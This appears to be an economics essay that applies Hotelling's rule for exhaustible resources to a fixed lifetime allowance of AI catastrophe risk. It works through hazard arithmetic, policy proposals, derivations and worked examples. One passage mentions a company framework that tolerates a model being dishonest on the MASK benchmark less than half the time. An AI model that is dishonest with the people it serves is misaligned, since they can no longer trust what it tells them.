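# Hotelling's Rule Applied to a Fixed Allowance of Catastrophic AI Risk

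## A fixed allowance of AI catastrophe risk and Hotelling's rule

Hotelling's rule, a result in the economics of exhaustible resources, concerns the owner of a fixed stock, such as a seam of ore, who must decide how much to sell this year and how much to leave in the ground. Along the best path, the value of a unit of ore, minus the cost of digging it up, rises at the rate of interest. The rule is named after the American economist Harold Hotelling (1931), who described it in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

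The same reasoning can apply to the dangers of advanced AI. Suppose a society sets a maximum total probability of AI catastrophe that it will accept over all time. This is its risk allowance. Each dangerous step in AI development uses up part of the allowance, leaving less for later systems. If risk behaves like ore in the relevant ways, its scarcity value should also rise at a fixed rate each year, so a system released in ten years should have to offer more benefit for the same risk than one released today.

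### Counting and spending risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines AI catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the term has that meaning here. The arithmetic would be the same for a wider definition that included, say, engineered pandemics.

Probabilities of catastrophe can't simply be added together. Two ventures that each carry a 50 percent chance of catastrophe carry a 75 percent chance together, because the second matters only if the world survives the first. A running total of risk can instead be kept by adding up the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Its sum over time is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11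 percent.

Conversely, a probability p of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − p). For small risks the two numbers are nearly the same, and an allowance of 1 percent is a cumulative hazard of about 0.01. The difference matters for large risks, since an allowance of 40 percent is a cumulative hazard of 0.51 and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe is one of 1.39. From here on, a "unit of risk" means a unit of cumulative hazard.

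Gan separates two sources of danger in a release, and both use up the allowance. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of speed. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up with every month of use. In a hypothetical case, a society has an allowance of 0.01, training a new model adds 0.002 of risk, and running it adds 0.0001 a month. After two years of service, the model has used 0.0044 of the allowance, leaving a little over half for everything that comes after.

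The phrase "spending on a release" is therefore slightly loose. The developer uses up part of the allowance in training, before any customer sees the model, and a powerful system that a company keeps for its own use also uses some. The amount depends on timing too, because safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. If the developer in the invented case waited until researchers had halved both hazards, the same model would use 0.0022. But Gan points out that slowing down by itself spreads the same capability gains over more months, which leaves step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard.

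The entries in the account are estimates made in advance, so if the model runs for two years and nothing goes wrong, the 0.0044 is still used up, though there is an argument, discussed below, that survival should restore the balance.

### The owner of the ore

Hotelling wrote at a time when conservationists argued that industry was using up natural resources too fast and selling them too cheaply. He was not sure they were right, and noted that monopolies were holding production back. It only seemed that extraction "can never be too slow for the public good", because for any proposed rate, somebody will point to eventual exhaustion and urge more delay. But ore that stays in the ground for ever benefits nobody, so extraction can be too slow, and the problem is to find the right pace.

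Gray's *Rent under the Assumption of Exhaustibility* (1914) was a forerunner of Hotelling's answer. It examined how the interest rate affects how intensively an owner works an exhaustible resource, and it treated the royalty from a mine as part of economic rent. Missemer, Gaspard and Ferreira da Cunha (2022), in *From Depreciation to Exhaustible Resources*, trace Hotelling's route to the subject through earlier work on how machines lose value with age. The two subjects are related because a mine, like a machine, is an asset that wears out as its owner uses it.

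Suppose a tonne of ore sells for $140 and costs $40 to extract, which leaves a net price of $100, and the interest rate is 5 percent. An owner who sells the tonne today and banks the $100 will have $105 in a year. If everyone expects next year's net price to be $110, ore in the ground is a better investment than money in the bank, so owners stop digging and the reduced supply pushes up today's price. If everyone expects $102, owners dig as fast as they can, which pushes down today's price and leaves less ore for next year, so next year's price rises. Only when the expected net price is $105 are owners indifferent between selling now and selling later, and only then will the market have some ore in both years. The same reasoning applies to each later year, so the net price has to rise at the rate of interest.

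The rule applies to the net price. In the example, the market price rises only 3.6 percent, from $140 to $145, because the extraction cost stays constant. The rule determines how fast the net price grows but not its starting level, which depends on the amount of ore and the demand for it. With a smaller deposit, the net price is higher at every date but still grows at 5 percent.

When the "owner" is a regulator deciding on behalf of everyone, the discount rate (r) takes the place of the interest rate, because a society cannot deposit benefits in a bank. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the society marks down later benefits against present ones. At 5 percent, a benefit of 105 next year counts as much as a benefit of 100 now.

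The regulator also needs a price for risk, even if nobody trades it. Economists call this a shadow price, and it is the benefit society would gain if it could accept one more unit of risk at a given date. It has two parts. The damage component reflects what a catastrophe would destroy, and it would exist even without an allowance. A careful society would count it against any risky project, as the mine owner counts the cost of digging. The scarcity rent exists only because the allowance is limited, so a unit of risk used today is unavailable to a later and perhaps better project. This rent corresponds to the net price of ore, and Hotelling's rule governs only this part.

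Suppose a regulator has one small slice of the allowance to assign. Using it on a project today would yield $50 billion in benefits after subtracting expected damage, while using it on a project next year would yield $54 billion. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the later project is worth $51.4 billion today, so the regulator should wait. With many slices to assign, the regulator keeps moving risk from the worse date to the better one until the last slice at each date has the same present value. The scarcity rent, which is the value of that last slice, then rises at 5 percent a year. Over ten years it grows by a factor of 1.63, so a release ten years from now must yield at least 1.63 times as much net benefit per unit of risk as a release today. The next section derives this result.

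### Risk contracts

Hotelling did not write about catastrophes. An early statement of the idea that catastrophe risk could be a limited, tradable quantity is *Risk Contracts*, a 2016 post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Its author subtitled it "A Crackpot Idea to Save the World" and, judging by the timestamps in the text, wrote it in 35 minutes.

The scheme was modeled on the market in permits to emit carbon dioxide. Anyone could run an experiment that might destroy the world if they could buy enough risk budget to cover it. Under the post's sample rules, a holder starts with a budget, such as a 5 × 10^-12 chance of destroying the world, and subtracts the risk of each action from it, never letting the balance fall below zero. A holder who passes some budget to another party must first use some of their own budget to cover the chance that the other party will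 break the rules. Anyone who creates a new intelligent agent must give it a budget out of their own. In the discussion under the post, the author suggested starting budgets of 10^-15 for each person alive in 2016, which for about 7.5 billion people adds up to a risk of roughly one in 130,000.

The last of those rules was meant for AI systems that build their own successors, and its author calculated how much safety work it would require. Assume that each extra unit of safety work halves the chance that a successor goes wrong, and that the chain of successors might never end. Each system then has to pass on a constant fraction of its risk budget. If the fraction is a half, the tenth successor has about a thousandth of the original budget and needs ten more units of safety work than the first system did. Safety work per generation grows linearly, and the total grows with the square of the number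 of generations.

One commenter argued that the probability of the end of the world is much harder to measure than carbon dioxide, especially to twelve decimal places. The author replied that a reliable upper bound would be enough, as it is when rocket engineers decide how many backup components to install. Another participant responded that Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, had also calculated its risks and still collapsed. On this view, pricing risk with a model leads people to shift from risks the model covers to risks it leaves out. This is a serious worry for AI, and a better upper bound does not address it if the bound comes from the same model.

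Another critic objected that the post subtracts probabilities, and used Russian roulette to show the error. Subtracting one sixth for each of seven pulls of the trigger, with a fresh spin each time, would use up seven sixths of a person's life, but the true chance of death is about 72 percent. The author correctly replied that the error is negligible for tiny risks. For large risks, using cumulative hazard removes it: each pull adds a hazard of 0.182, seven pulls add 1.28, and 1 − e^(−1.28) is about 72 percent. The same critic also argued that a budget should renew itself after each survival, a deeper objection that better arithmetic cannot settle.

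The hardest question in the thread was where the number comes from. The critic asked why, if somebody chooses the budget by weighing harms against benefits, we shouldn't weigh them for each decision instead and drop the budget. That would mean charging every project only the damage component, with no scarcity rent. The author's best reply was about coordination. An individual might accept a one in a thousand chance of destroying the world for a large enough personal gain, and if many people reasoned that way, the world would not last long. A fixed total protects against this. That is a decent argument for having some limit, but it does little to show that the limit should be one in 130,000 or any other particular figure.

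The post describes a budget that passes from one system to the next, but it includes no dates or discount rate, so the holder has no basis for choosing between using the budget this year and using it in twenty years. Hotelling's rule would provide one.

### Limits on risk in 2026

No known law or laboratory policy sets a lifetime total of acceptable AI catastrophe risk. For now, Hotelling's rule for AI risk applies only to a hypothetical regime, and most limits that people have proposed or adopted take other forms.

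The closest proposal to a fixed allowance is a cap on risk per month. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes an option to hold each company below 1 percent existential risk a month. Such a cap limits total risk only if it also has a fixed duration. Three companies that each stayed just under the limit would together produce about a 42 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months and 66 percent over three years.

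Other proposals limit computing power, which is easier to observe than risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training, with thresholds measured in arithmetic operations. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a hard cap on the total computation that goes into a neural network and a limit on the rate of computation. Neither proposal converts its limits into a probability of catastrophe that developers could use up.

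Company policies are vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The law relies on these frameworks. Signatories to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act must submit theirs to the EU's AI Office, and California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million for violating them.

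When a company does give numbers, they may not measure the chance of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes one framework under which a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Converting these test scores into a chance of catastrophe would require a risk model, which the framework does not include.

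Risk specialists who want numerical limits tend to ask for a rate. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends stating tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, such as per year. Older industries also set limits as rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, and a British nuclear limit of one in 10,000 per plant-year for the risk of death.

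Rates suit aviation because the industry survives its accidents and can count crashes, compare them with the target and make corrections. That isn't possible after an irreversible loss of control over AI. A rate that looks modest can also add up, since a hazard of 1 percent a year means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a century. This is probably the best reason to take a lifetime total seriously, even though no government has adopted one. Ziosi and colleagues list the build-up of risk across the whole industry as an open problem. Developers often judge a new model by how much risk it adds relative to their previous model or a competitor's. Because that baseline changes each time, the absolute level of risk can rise unnoticed. A running total of cumulative hazard would at least show the rise, provided the underlying estimates were sound.

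Recent technical work uses the phrase "risk budget" with a different meaning. In *CENTRY*, a proposed system for monitoring AI in use, Banerjee and Raju (2026) assign maximum risks to an AI system's data, hardware and models, and track how much of the budget the system is using at each moment. When the system's risk falls, that part of the budget becomes available again. No scarcity rent builds up over time, because using the budget today doesn't reduce what is available later.

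*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) does work with cumulative hazard, but the regulator in its model minimizes that hazard within fixed limits on how much service customers may lose and how late any new capability may arrive. Under a risk allowance, total risk would instead be fixed, and the regulator would look for the dates at which taking that risk does the most good.

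## Theory: why the price of risk must rise at the discount rate

Suppose a regulator has a fixed total of risk to spread over time and wants to get as much benefit from it as possible. Let h(t) be the hazard rate that the society accepts t years from now, and let B(h, t) be the yearly benefit it gets from AI by accepting that hazard. A society that accepts more risk can train stronger models and use them more widely, so the benefit rises with h. But developers would put the first slices of risk into the most valuable projects, so each further slice adds less than the one before. With a discount rate r and an allowance R, the regulator chooses the whole path of h to maximize

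∫ e^(−rt) B(h(t), t) dt, subject to ∫ h(t) dt ≤ R.

Both integrals run from today into the indefinite future. The factor e^(−rt) converts a benefit t years away into its present value, and the second integral is the cumulative hazard. For now, B leaves out what a catastrophe would destroy, and the calculation ignores the chance that a catastrophe has already ended the benefits by year t. The next section adds both.

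Engineers already solve a version of this problem that involves no discounting. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) describes a method that divides a maximum probability of failure for a whole plan among the constraints the plan might violate. The shares can add up to no more than that maximum, and the method looks for the division that gives the plan the lowest cost, treating risk like any other scarce resource. The regulator's problem is similar, except that the regulator divides the total among dates.

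### Swapping risk between dates

A path is the best one only if the regulator cannot gain by moving a little risk from one date to another. The marginal benefit, B_h, is the extra benefit per unit of additional risk accepted at a given date. This is the shadow price of risk, and it is all scarcity rent because the damage component is left out.

Taking a sliver of risk, ε, away from date t costs the society e^(−rt) B_h(t) × ε in present value. Adding the same sliver at date s gains it e^(−rs) B_h(s) × ε. If the gain is larger than the loss, the regulator should make the swap, and if it is smaller, the regulator should make the opposite swap. On the best path neither swap helps, so the gain and the loss must be equal for every pair of dates at which the society accepts some risk. The present value of the marginal benefit is therefore the same at all those dates. If we call that value λ, then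 e^(−rt) B_h = λ, or

B_h = λe^(rt).

Under Hotelling's rule for risk, the price of risk starts at λ and grows at the discount rate r. With continuous compounding, a rate of 5 percent raises the price by 5.1 percent in a year. The starting price λ is also the present value of adding one more unit to the allowance, whenever the society uses it.

The standard method for maximizing under a constraint gives the same answer. The regulator charges λ per unit of risk and, at each date, picks the h that maximizes e^(−rt) B(h, t) − λh. The charge is the same at every date because a unit of risk uses up the same amount of the allowance whenever society takes it. At some dates, even the first small amount of risk may be worth less than λe^(rt) per unit, and the regulator then accepts none.

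*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) applies this swap test to many kinds of stock, including household savings and the energy that an animal can put into growth or offspring. In the general version, a stock may grow while its owner holds it, and that growth counts toward the return from waiting. Neither ore nor a fixed allowance grows, so the whole return has to come from a rising price. If unused allowance grew by 2 percent a year, the price of risk would need to rise by only 3 percent.

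Their analysis also shows why diminishing returns matter. If the benefit per unit of risk at each date did not depend on how many units the society used then, the regulator would use the whole allowance on the date when that benefit had the highest present value. Because each extra unit used at a given date brings less benefit than the one before, the regulator does better by spreading them over time. One large, indivisible release cannot be spread out in this way, and a later section covers that case.

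### A two-period example

The numbers in this section are illustrative. Suppose the allowance is a cumulative hazard of 0.01, or roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Throughout the section, one unit of risk is a hazard of 0.001, or about 0.1 percentage point, so R = 10.

The society can use its units of risk this year or next. If it uses x units in a year, the marginal benefit is 10 − x trillion dollars per unit, so it starts at $10 trillion per unit and falls to zero at ten units. The discount rate is 5 percent a year.

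An even split is a natural first guess. With five units in each year, the last sliver is worth $5 trillion per unit in both. But $5 trillion next year is worth only $4.76 trillion today, so the society gains by moving some risk forward. It should continue until next year's marginal benefit is 1.05 times this year's:

10 − x₂ = 1.05 × (10 − x₁), with x₁ + x₂ = 10.

The solution is 5.12 units this year and 4.88 next year. The price of risk is $4.88 trillion per unit this year and $5.12 trillion next year, a rise of 5 percent. (The prices mirror the quantities only because the allowance and the highest marginal benefit both happen to be ten.)

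Getting the split exactly right is worth little here. The best plan yields $73.23 trillion in present value, and the even split yields only about $15 billion less. But using seven units this year and three next year loses $3.4 trillion, and using all ten at once reduces the total to $50 trillion, because the last few units go to projects with almost no value.

With an allowance of five units instead of ten, the prices are $7.32 trillion and $7.68 trillion, again a 5 percent rise.

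The method is commonly taught in resource economics courses. Sartzetakis's lecture *Dynamic Efficiency & Sustainable Development* describes a society with 20 units of a mineral, a discount rate of 10 percent and a marginal net benefit of 6 − 0.4q dollars, where q is the number of units extracted in a period. The society should extract 10.24 units in the first period and 9.76 in the second, and the scarcity rent rises from $1.905 to $2.095. If it ignored the second period when deciding how much to extract in the first, it would extract 15 units, and total value would fall from $76.4 to $67.7.

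### A longer horizon

To follow the price over decades, let the marginal benefit be 2.5/h, where h is now in units per year. Doubling the rate of risk-taking then halves the value of the last unit. The allowance is still ten units and the discount rate is still 5 percent. Hotelling's rule requires

2.5/h = λe^(0.05t), so h = (2.5/λ) e^(−0.05t).

Over all time, this path uses 50/λ units, which must equal the allowance of ten, so λ = 5. The price of risk starts at $5 trillion per unit, and the society at first uses half a unit, or 0.05 percentage points, a year. It always uses the remaining allowance at a rate of 5 percent a year. After 13.9 years, half the allowance is gone and the price has doubled to $10 trillion. After 50 years, the price is about $61 trillion and 0.8 units remain. The allowance never quite runs out, because in this example the value of an additional unit of risk rises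 without limit as annual use approaches zero.

If the regulator instead started the price at $4 trillion and raised it at 5 percent, developers would want 12.5 units in all, so the allowance of ten would run out after 32 years. If the price started at $6 trillion, they would use only 8.3 units, and the other 1.7 would be wasted. Developers would use exactly ten units only if the price started at $5 trillion.

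An error in the starting price can stay hidden for a long time. Nordhaus (1973), in *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, showed this with investors who buy mineral deposits to resell a year later. They check only that the price is rising at the rate of interest, and many paths pass that check, including one that starts too low. To catch the error, someone has to add up all future use and compare it with the stock. Nordhaus doubted that many people in the market could or would do that for several decades ahead. In the example above, the path that starts at $4 trillion passes the yearly check for 32 years and then fails abruptly.

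A higher discount rate lowers the starting price of risk and makes it rise faster. At 2 percent, the price starts at $12.5 trillion and the society takes 35 years to use half its allowance. At 10 percent, it starts at $2.5 trillion and half the allowance is gone in seven years. A regulator who cares less about the future charges less for risk today, so the society uses its allowance sooner.

### A safe substitute

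A price that rises forever is implausible if a substitute could provide the same benefits at a higher cost but without catastrophe risk. The substitute might be a kind of AI that developers can prove safe, or slower research by people using weaker tools. Nordhaus called the equivalent in energy a "backstop technology". His example was nuclear power from breeder or fusion reactors, which would be expensive but have almost unlimited fuel.

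Suppose a safe substitute can replace one unit of risk for $20 trillion. The price of a unit of risk can't exceed that, because above it everyone would choose the substitute. On the best path, the allowance runs out just as the price reaches $20 trillion. If it ran out earlier, the price would jump to $20 trillion, and society would have done better saving some of the allowance for after the jump. If some were left when the price reached $20 trillion, its price could rise no further, so its present value would shrink every year.

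Two conditions then determine the path. The price must reach 20 at the exhaustion date T, so λe^(0.05T) = 20. The society must also use ten units by then, so (50/λ)(1 − e^(−0.05T)) = 10. Together they give a starting price of $4 trillion, and the allowance runs out after 32 years. If the substitute costs $10 trillion instead, the starting price is $3.33 trillion and the allowance runs out after 22 years.

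| Cost of the safe substitute ($ trillion per unit) | Starting price of risk ($ trillion per unit) | Initial use (percentage points a year) | Half the allowance gone | Allowance runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 5.00 | 0.050 | 13.9 years | Never |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0.063 | 10.2 years | 32.2 years |
| 20 now, falling 2% a year | 3.55 | 0.070 | 8.8 years | 24.7 years |
| 10 | 3.33 | 0.075 | 8.1 years | 22.0 years |

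The substitute affects the price long before anyone uses it. Nordhaus showed that today's scarcity rent is the price at the date of the switch to the substitute, discounted to the present. Here, $20 trillion discounted over 32.2 years at 5 percent is $4 trillion. So the rent is low if the substitute is cheap, if the switch is far off or, in most cases, if the discount rate is high.

In Nordhaus's simplest case, annual use does not depend on the price, so doubling the stock doubles the time until the switch. A rent that was a tenth of the substitute's cost would fall to a hundredth. The effect is milder when people respond to prices. If the society in the example had 20 units of allowance and a substitute costing $20 trillion, the rent would start at $2.22 trillion instead of $4 trillion. People would take more risk each year at the lower price, so the allowance would last 44 years rather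 than the 64 it would last if use did not respond to price.

Even a small rent can matter later. Nordhaus considered a case in which rent is only 5 percent of a mineral's price, extraction costs make up the rest, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The price rises 8 percent in the first decade, 19 percent in the second and 41 percent in the third, and the increase eventually approaches 159 percent a decade. Likewise, if the damage component made up most of the price of AI risk, a regulator could see the total price barely move for years and wrongly conclude that scarcity wasn't a concern.

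### Cheaper safety and the green paradox

The table implies that the society takes more risk today if it expects safety to become cheaper. If the regulator learns that the substitute will cost $10 trillion rather than $20 trillion, the price of risk drops at once from $4 trillion to $3.33 trillion, and the society uses its allowance 20 percent faster. Steady progress in safety research has a similar effect (third row). *From Hotelling to Backstop Technology* concludes that a substitute likewise lowers a mineral's current price and speeds up its extraction. The suppliers' planning horizon also depends on how fast the substitute improves.

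This effect closely resembles what climate economists call the green paradox. Hans-Werner Sinn argued that Europe's green policies could speed up fossil fuel extraction, because gradually tightening policy lowers future fuel prices more than current ones (Sinn 2009, *The Green Paradox*). Oil in the ground then gains value more slowly, so its owners have a reason to pump it sooner.

Some evidence from oil markets supports this mechanism. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, studied oil futures and the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions but never became law. They estimate that its passage would have raised current world oil consumption by 2 to 4 percent. Oil futures also lost value after two court rulings that pointed to less use of fossil fuels. However, an effect on oil is a poor guide to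 how large the effect on AI risk would be.

Whether the green paradox does harm depends on how much fuel owners eventually extract. Van der Ploeg and Withagen's *Is There Really A Green Paradox?* distinguishes a weak version, in which cheaper clean energy raises emissions now, from a strong version, in which it also increases total climate damage. In their model of a market without a carbon tax, the strong version holds if owners extract all the fuel, because the damage then comes sooner. If clean energy is cheap enough, owners leave some fuel in the ground for good, and total damage may fall.

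The AI risk example resembles the case in which owners extract everything. The society uses all ten units whatever the substitute costs, so cheaper safety leads it to take the risk sooner without reducing the total. This happens because the example leaves out the damage component. If the regulator also counted the harm that each unit of risk could do, and the substitute cost less than that harm, the society would leave part of its allowance unused and total risk would fall.

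Another difference from climate change is that oil companies in Sinn's account ignore the damage from warming, so their haste is a market failure. The regulator in the example uses risk sooner because saving it has become less valuable, which is the right response if the allowance itself is right. But the regulator's forecast may be wrong. If it expects a substitute to cost $10 trillion and learns after ten years that it will cost $20 trillion, society will have used 5.9 units of risk instead of the 4.9 it would have used with a correct forecast. The price of risk then has to jump from $5.50 trillion to $7.58 trillion, and developers must cut their risk-taking by 27 percent at once. Under a fixed allowance, too much optimism about safety research therefore does harm even if no catastrophe occurs.

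### What the rule assumes

The derivation assumes that the total is binding: the society would use more risk if it could. In the two-period example, the society would use at most ten units in each year, so an allowance of 25 units would leave five unused. An extra unit would then be worth nothing, and λ would be zero. The rule would still hold trivially, but the price would never rise, because zero growing at 5 percent is still zero. Sartzetakis gives the same case for the mineral, where any stock of 30 units or more leaves no scarcity and no rent.

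This has happened with permits to emit carbon dioxide. *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) describes the first phase of the European market, which ran from 2005 to 2007. Governments issued too many permits, and companies could not carry unused ones into the next phase. By December 2007 the price had fallen to zero. Emitting carbon dioxide still did harm, just as AI risk under a slack allowance would still carry its damage component.

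The regulator also has to know how much allowance is left. With minerals, exploration changes the known stock. *Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (2022) models a price that follows Hotelling's rule until the next round of exploration, when it can jump up or down. Because of these jumps, the rule holds throughout only in expectation, averaged over what exploration might find.

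A society sets its own allowance of risk, but it can still learn that earlier models were more dangerous than it thought, and so that it has used more of the allowance than its accounts show. In the example without a substitute, the price is $10 trillion when five units remain. Suppose a new study is about to show that the true balance is either four units or six, with equal probability. The price will then jump to $12.50 trillion or fall to $8.33 trillion. A regulator who knows the study is coming should already charge the average of the two, $10.42 trillion. This is more than $10 trillion because losing a unit raises the price by more than gaining one lowers it. In practice, estimates of AI risk can differ by far more than this, so the jumps could easily be much larger than a yearly rise of 5 percent.

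The swap argument needs risk to move freely between dates. A separate cap on each month or year prevents that, so each period's price is set independently. If the two-period society could use at most four units this year and six next year, the price would fall from $6 trillion this year to $4 trillion next year, and nobody could profit from the difference. If the regulator allowed banking but not borrowing, the price could rise more slowly than the discount rate but not faster, because people would respond to a faster rise by saving their allowance.

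Technology can also restrict the movement of risk between years. Gan notes that state hazard continues even during a pause in development. Suppose the models already in use create 0.3 units of hazard a year. In the example without a substitute, hazard on the best path falls below that level after about ten years. From then on, the regulator would have to withdraw some models or accept more risk than the plan allows.

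Finally, the derivation assumes one planner who controls the whole allowance and can bind its successors. Tradable shares could in principle produce the same result, because their owners would choose between using them now and later, as a mine owner does with ore. But the owners would have to trust that the shares will last. A company that sees a 5 percent chance each year of the government canceling its unused allowance will want the price to rise by about 10 percent a year, to compensate for the risk of losing it. If all companies expect this, the price in the example without a substitute starts at $2.5 trillion instead of $5 trillion, and they use the allowance twice as fast at the start. Companies that discount future profits at 10 percent for ordinary business reasons would have the same effect. Nordhaus thought private discount rates were probably too high for resource decisions, because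 taxes and uninsurable risks raise the return that owners demand.

Developers have even less reason to wait if they all draw on one allowance with no individual shares, because a competitor can use whatever one company saves. Each would treat the scarcity rent as zero, and the allowance would run out much sooner than it would on the best path.

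## Theory: how catastrophe risk differs from a mineral deposit

A society that takes a unit of AI risk may lose everything that would have come afterwards, whereas a mine owner who digs up a tonne of ore this year still has a business next year. The calculation so far left out this possible loss, and including it changes the formula for the price of risk.

### Catastrophe ends later benefits

Let H(t) be the cumulative hazard up to date t. The chance that the society is still there to receive the benefits of date t is e^(−H(t)), so the regulator now chooses the path of h to maximize

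∫ e^(−rt − H(t)) B(h(t), t) dt, subject to ∫ h(t) dt ≤ R.

B must also now include everything a catastrophe would destroy, both the ordinary goods of life and the gains from AI. Adding the ordinary goods increases the loss from a catastrophe but leaves the marginal benefit B_h unchanged, because those goods don't depend on how much risk the society takes this year.

The value of surviving, V(t), is the sum of all benefits from date t onward, discounted back to t and weighted by the chance of living to receive them:

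V(t) = ∫ e^(−r(s − t) − (H(s) − H(t))) B(h(s), s) ds, for all s from t onward.

Suppose the society accepts an extra sliver of risk, ε, at date t. It gains B_h × ε at that date, and the added chance of catastrophe costs it V(t) × ε in expectation. Both matter only if the society has survived until t, so the net gain is worth e^(−rt − H(t)) (B_h − V(t)) × ε today. By the swap test, the present value of the net gain per unit of risk must be the same number, λ, at every date when the society takes some risk, and so

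B_h = V(t) + λe^(rt + H(t)).

V(t) is the damage component of the price and λe^(rt + H(t)) is the scarcity rent. Carbon prices can have the same two parts. Only the rent follows Hotelling's rule, and it now rises at the discount rate plus the hazard rate. The hazard rate is added to compensate for the chance that a catastrophe makes the saved allowance worthless before it is used. The rent's average over all possible futures, counting it as zero after a catastrophe, still rises at r.

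The survival correction hardly matters for a small allowance. Over the whole path it multiplies the rent by e^R, which equals 1/(1 − p) for an allowance with total probability p. That is a factor of 1.01 for an allowance of 1 percent and 1.67 for one of 40 percent. The correction to the rent's annual growth rate also depends on how quickly the society takes the risk. If it used a 40 percent allowance within 18 months, the hazard rate would average 34 percent a year, and the rent would have to rise at about 39 percent a year instead of 5 percent. Over those 18 months, discounting would raise the rent by 8 percent, and the survival correction would raise it by 67 percent.

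Hotelling's rule does not apply to the damage component. Survival yields benefits every year, much as a share pays dividends, whereas ore in the ground yields none. If the hazard is negligible, the value of survival, V, stays constant when those benefits are constant and grows by 2 percent a year when they do. The total price of risk therefore rises at an average of the growth rates of the rent and the damage component, weighted by each one's share of the price.

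In the two-period example, the society has ten units of risk, each a hazard of 0.001. Suppose survival is worth $100 trillion a year forever, a little less than the world's annual output. At a discount rate of 5 percent, V is then $2,000 trillion, and each unit of risk causes $2 trillion in expected damage. The table gives the result for this and other values. It leaves out the survival correction, which would add about half a percentage point to the rise in the rent.

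| Damage component ($ trillion per unit) | Units used this year and next | Scarcity rent this year and next ($ trillion per unit) | Rise in the total price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.12 and 4.88 | 4.88 and 5.12 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 5.07 and 4.93 | 2.93 and 3.07 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 5.02 and 4.98 | 0.98 and 1.02 | 1.0% |
| 6 | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 0% |

While the allowance binds, the total price stays close to $5 trillion a unit as damage rises, because the damage component replaces the rent. Once damage reaches $5 trillion a unit, the rent is zero. At $6 trillion, the society would use only eight of its ten units, so removing the legal limit of ten units would change nothing.

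A patient society can easily be in that position. If survival is worth $100 trillion a year, its present value at a 2 percent discount rate is $5,000 trillion, so a unit of risk does $5 trillion of expected damage and the rent disappears. People who put great weight on future generations would choose an even higher V. Hotelling's rule matters only for a society that values survival little enough, or the benefits of AI highly enough, to want to take more risk than its allowance permits.

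V also depends on how dangerous the future looks. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, model a population in which each person faces a constant risk of dying and humanity faces a separate constant risk of extinction. A selfish person discounts the future for both risks. A family line that replaces every death with a birth can ignore individual mortality, but it still discounts for the full extinction risk, because having children offers no protection against everybody dying at once. They conclude that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it.

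In the price formula, this effect lowers V. If the society in the example expected a hazard of 5 percent every year forever, survival would be worth $1,000 trillion instead of $2,000 trillion, and the damage from each unit of risk today would halve. A firm allowance limits the effect. If the remaining cumulative hazard is at most 0.01, V can be at most 1 percent lower than it would be without risk, for the same yearly benefits.

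Growiec and Prettner note that macroeconomic models typically use a discount rate of about 5 percent a year. If economists inferred that figure from the behavior of people who already fear extinction, adding the hazard rate to it would count the same risk twice.

V already includes what a catastrophe would destroy, so a positive rent means that, by its own calculation, the society would gain by exceeding its limit. Anyone who defends a binding allowance therefore needs a reason to keep the limit despite that calculation. Perhaps the regulator doesn't trust its estimate of V, or many of the people at risk never consented. The reason affects what the society should do after it takes a risk and survives.

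### Does survival refill the allowance?

Mining ore depletes a deposit, but it is less clear that taking a risk depletes an allowance if no catastrophe follows. In 2016, a critic of *Risk Contracts* illustrated this problem with a drive to the movies. On Thursday, Friday's trip looks like an extra one in ten million chance of death. By Saturday, the driver is home unharmed and, the critic wrote, "still has '100%' of risk to allocate anew." On this view, keeping a running total of past risks makes people too cautious.

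The author replied that the budget does not refill. In the author's view, an action uses up budget according to the best estimate of its risk, which is the share of possible futures the action has spoiled, and a safe outcome doesn't restore those futures. The critic answered that someone who pulls the trigger in Russian roulette and hears a click still has a whole future ahead, because the futures with a bullet are no longer possible.

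The author and the critic agree about the facts, but the author measures the chance of catastrophe from the start and the critic measures it from now. Suppose a society has used five of its ten units of risk and survived. If it keeps to the plan, its chance of catastrophe from now on is 0.5 percent, while its founders accepted 1 percent. The survivors can reasonably ask why they should accept less risk than their founders did.

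If they aren't, the allowance changes from a lifetime limit of 1 percent to a yearly cap of 1 percent. If the regulator restores all ten units after every safe year, a unit saved in December is worth nothing in January, because the balance returns to ten either way. Each year's decision is therefore independent of every other year's. In the earlier example without a safe substitute, the price of risk started at $5 trillion a unit and rose forever. With a yearly reset, it rises from $0.244 trillion to $0.256 trillion over the year, then falls back on January 1. The society uses ten units every year, and the cumulative chance of catastrophe passes 50 percent after 69 years.

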